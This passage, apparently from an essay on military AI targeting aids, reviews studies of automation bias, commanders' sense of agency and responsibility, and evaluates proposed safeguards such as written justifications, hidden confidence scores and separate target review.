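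Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. The public made almost no distinction. An adviser's track record is a good reason to trust it, so this is some evidence that the cadets were more receptive to reasons. It doesn't show that their training caused this, since cadets may differ from other students before they arrive.

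The study also illustrates why an investigator needs to know what an officer thought before she saw the software's advice. Kahn and colleagues count a person as averse to the algorithm if she does not switch her answer after correct advice, and they report this in about 45% of rounds in both groups. But only about half the rounds contained correct advice, so if all of these were real rejections, people rejected almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The figure probably includes many rounds in which the person's first answer already matched the algorithm's, so she had no reason to switch. An approval log has the same weakness, because if Adler approves the software's top target, the log doesn't show whether she deferred to the software or had reached the same view herself.

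Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, summarizes the newest results, from two experiments in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

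These soldiers seem to have been warier of software than Holbrook's participants, but the studies measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people abandoned their own answer, while the Israeli study compared trust in software with trust in people. Soldiers could trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer and still trust both too much. More information closed the gap, which is encouraging because it suggests that the soldiers cared about the evidence as well as its source. But we can't say that their decisions improved without knowing which strikes were justified.

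None of these four studies tests Talbert's triage trap, because participants always knew which answers were possible. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how an officer like Adler would have responded to D.

### Feeling responsible, and seeming responsible

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, studied how the number of options changes the sense of agency, which is a person's feeling that she is the author of what she does. Participants could press one particular button, any of three, or any of seven. They heard a tone a fifth of a second after the press and used a clock on the screen to report when either the press or the tone had occurred. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, and psychologists use this compression as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

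The compression, calculated from Barlas and Obhi's averages, was about 12 milliseconds with one button, 30 with three and 67 with seven. With data from 23 people, only the difference between one and seven buttons was statistically significant. Every button produced the same tone, so participants had no reason to prefer one to another. The result suggests that having more options strengthens people's sense of agency, even when the options all have the same effect. A screen with seven nearly identical targets might therefore make Adler feel more responsible without giving her any better option.

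Military rank may also affect the sense of agency. Oimann and Salatino's (2025) review of research on commanders and AI describes experiments in which both the people giving orders and those carrying them out had a reduced sense of agency. They also report that working with an autonomous system did not seem to reduce the sense of agency of people making moral decisions. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even for a good purpose. Officers may therefore find it harder to feel that a refusal is their own act, which is relevant to training them to refuse. But Oimann and Salatino note that we generally hold commanders responsible even when they feel little agency.

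Psychologists have also studied how responsible people seem to others. For a 2006 study by Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley, participants read a story in which hijackers force a man to kill a friend. They held him more responsible if he wanted to do it than if he didn't, even when he had no other option. Jason Miller and Adam Feltz reported in 2011 that people given Frankfurt cases tended to judge the agent responsible and blameworthy even though he had no alternative.

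Such findings count against anyone who defends PAP as common sense. They can't show that PAP is false, because most people could be mistaken about responsibility, as they have been about other moral questions. Readers may also not fully accept what a story stipulates. If they still assume that Jones could have resisted Black, their verdict is consistent with PAP.

Lay judgments are a better guide to how the public will react. Oimann and Salatino describe a survey by Markus Kneer and Markus Christen about a war crime committed by either a human pilot or an autonomous weapon. Participants in Germany and the United States held the commander more responsible if she had sent the autonomous weapon, while those in Japan held her equally responsible in both cases. Many participants were also willing to blame the weapon. Adler's software doesn't fire anything, but the survey gives her little reason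 to expect that people will excuse her because a machine was involved.

### Safeguards that help, and safeguards that only keep records

Talbert proposes several safeguards for commanders who use such software. An army could test each one by running the exercise with and without it. Suppose 20 targets have departed, and officers notice 4 of them without the safeguard and 13 with it. The safeguard has then made them more sensitive to a target's departure as a reason not to strike. If they notice only 5 with it, the difference could easily be chance, and the army may have gained only a better record of what the officers missed.

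One proposal is that the person authorizing a strike should first state in a sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment, and pause if she can't. The words "at that moment" might prompt her to check whether the target is still there. But she only has to give reasons in favour. Adler could write "B is a large ammunition store and we must destroy it before dawn" without having looked at the civilian estimate. If the form required the strongest reason against the strike instead, she would be more likely to look at that estimate, and in version 3 she might notice that its column was missing.

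A written reason is also weak evidence of why its writer made a decision. *Robots in the moral loop* describes 62 US military cadets who worked with a robot or human adviser for three months and then faced a dilemma about soldiers' and civilians' lives. The adviser recommended an answer, and the cadets explained their decisions in writing. Nobody in the robot group mentioned following the advice blindly. Those who followed it gave reasons of their own, for example that fewer people would die. Those reasons may have persuaded them, but cadets who had simply deferred could have written the same thing. Talbert recognizes that requiring written reasons can turn into "ritualized compliance".

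Talbert suggests hiding the confidence score until the analyst has made a first judgment. This would show an investigator whether the score changed her mind, which an ordinary log can't. It might not improve her judgment, though, because she would already have seen the software's recommendation. Holbrook's participants made a choice before they heard any advice, and most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, or giving advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but they may not work as well for a commander with four minutes to decide.

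Separating the person who finds a target from the one who authorizes the strike could make the joint process more sensitive, because a second officer may notice what the first overlooked. It would help less if both relied on the same outdated image. At Minab, reviewers reportedly looked at the building several times without correcting its label. A second reviewer needs independent information, such as a new photograph, and enough time to examine it. Talbert accepts that the separation would require more staff and time, and that small units might have to settle for a short pause or a second check.

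Making it as easy to challenge a target as to approve it could help officers who see a problem but don't act on it. If one click opened the underlying evidence, officers might also notice more problems. But fewer clicks probably won't help an officer who is afraid to object. Amoroso and colleagues observe that someone who overrides the software can expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, whereas someone who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Talbert agrees that better screens will fail if the organization rewards only speed. An army that wanted officers to challenge targets would have to protect those who declined a strike for good reasons, even when the target later turned out to be genuine.
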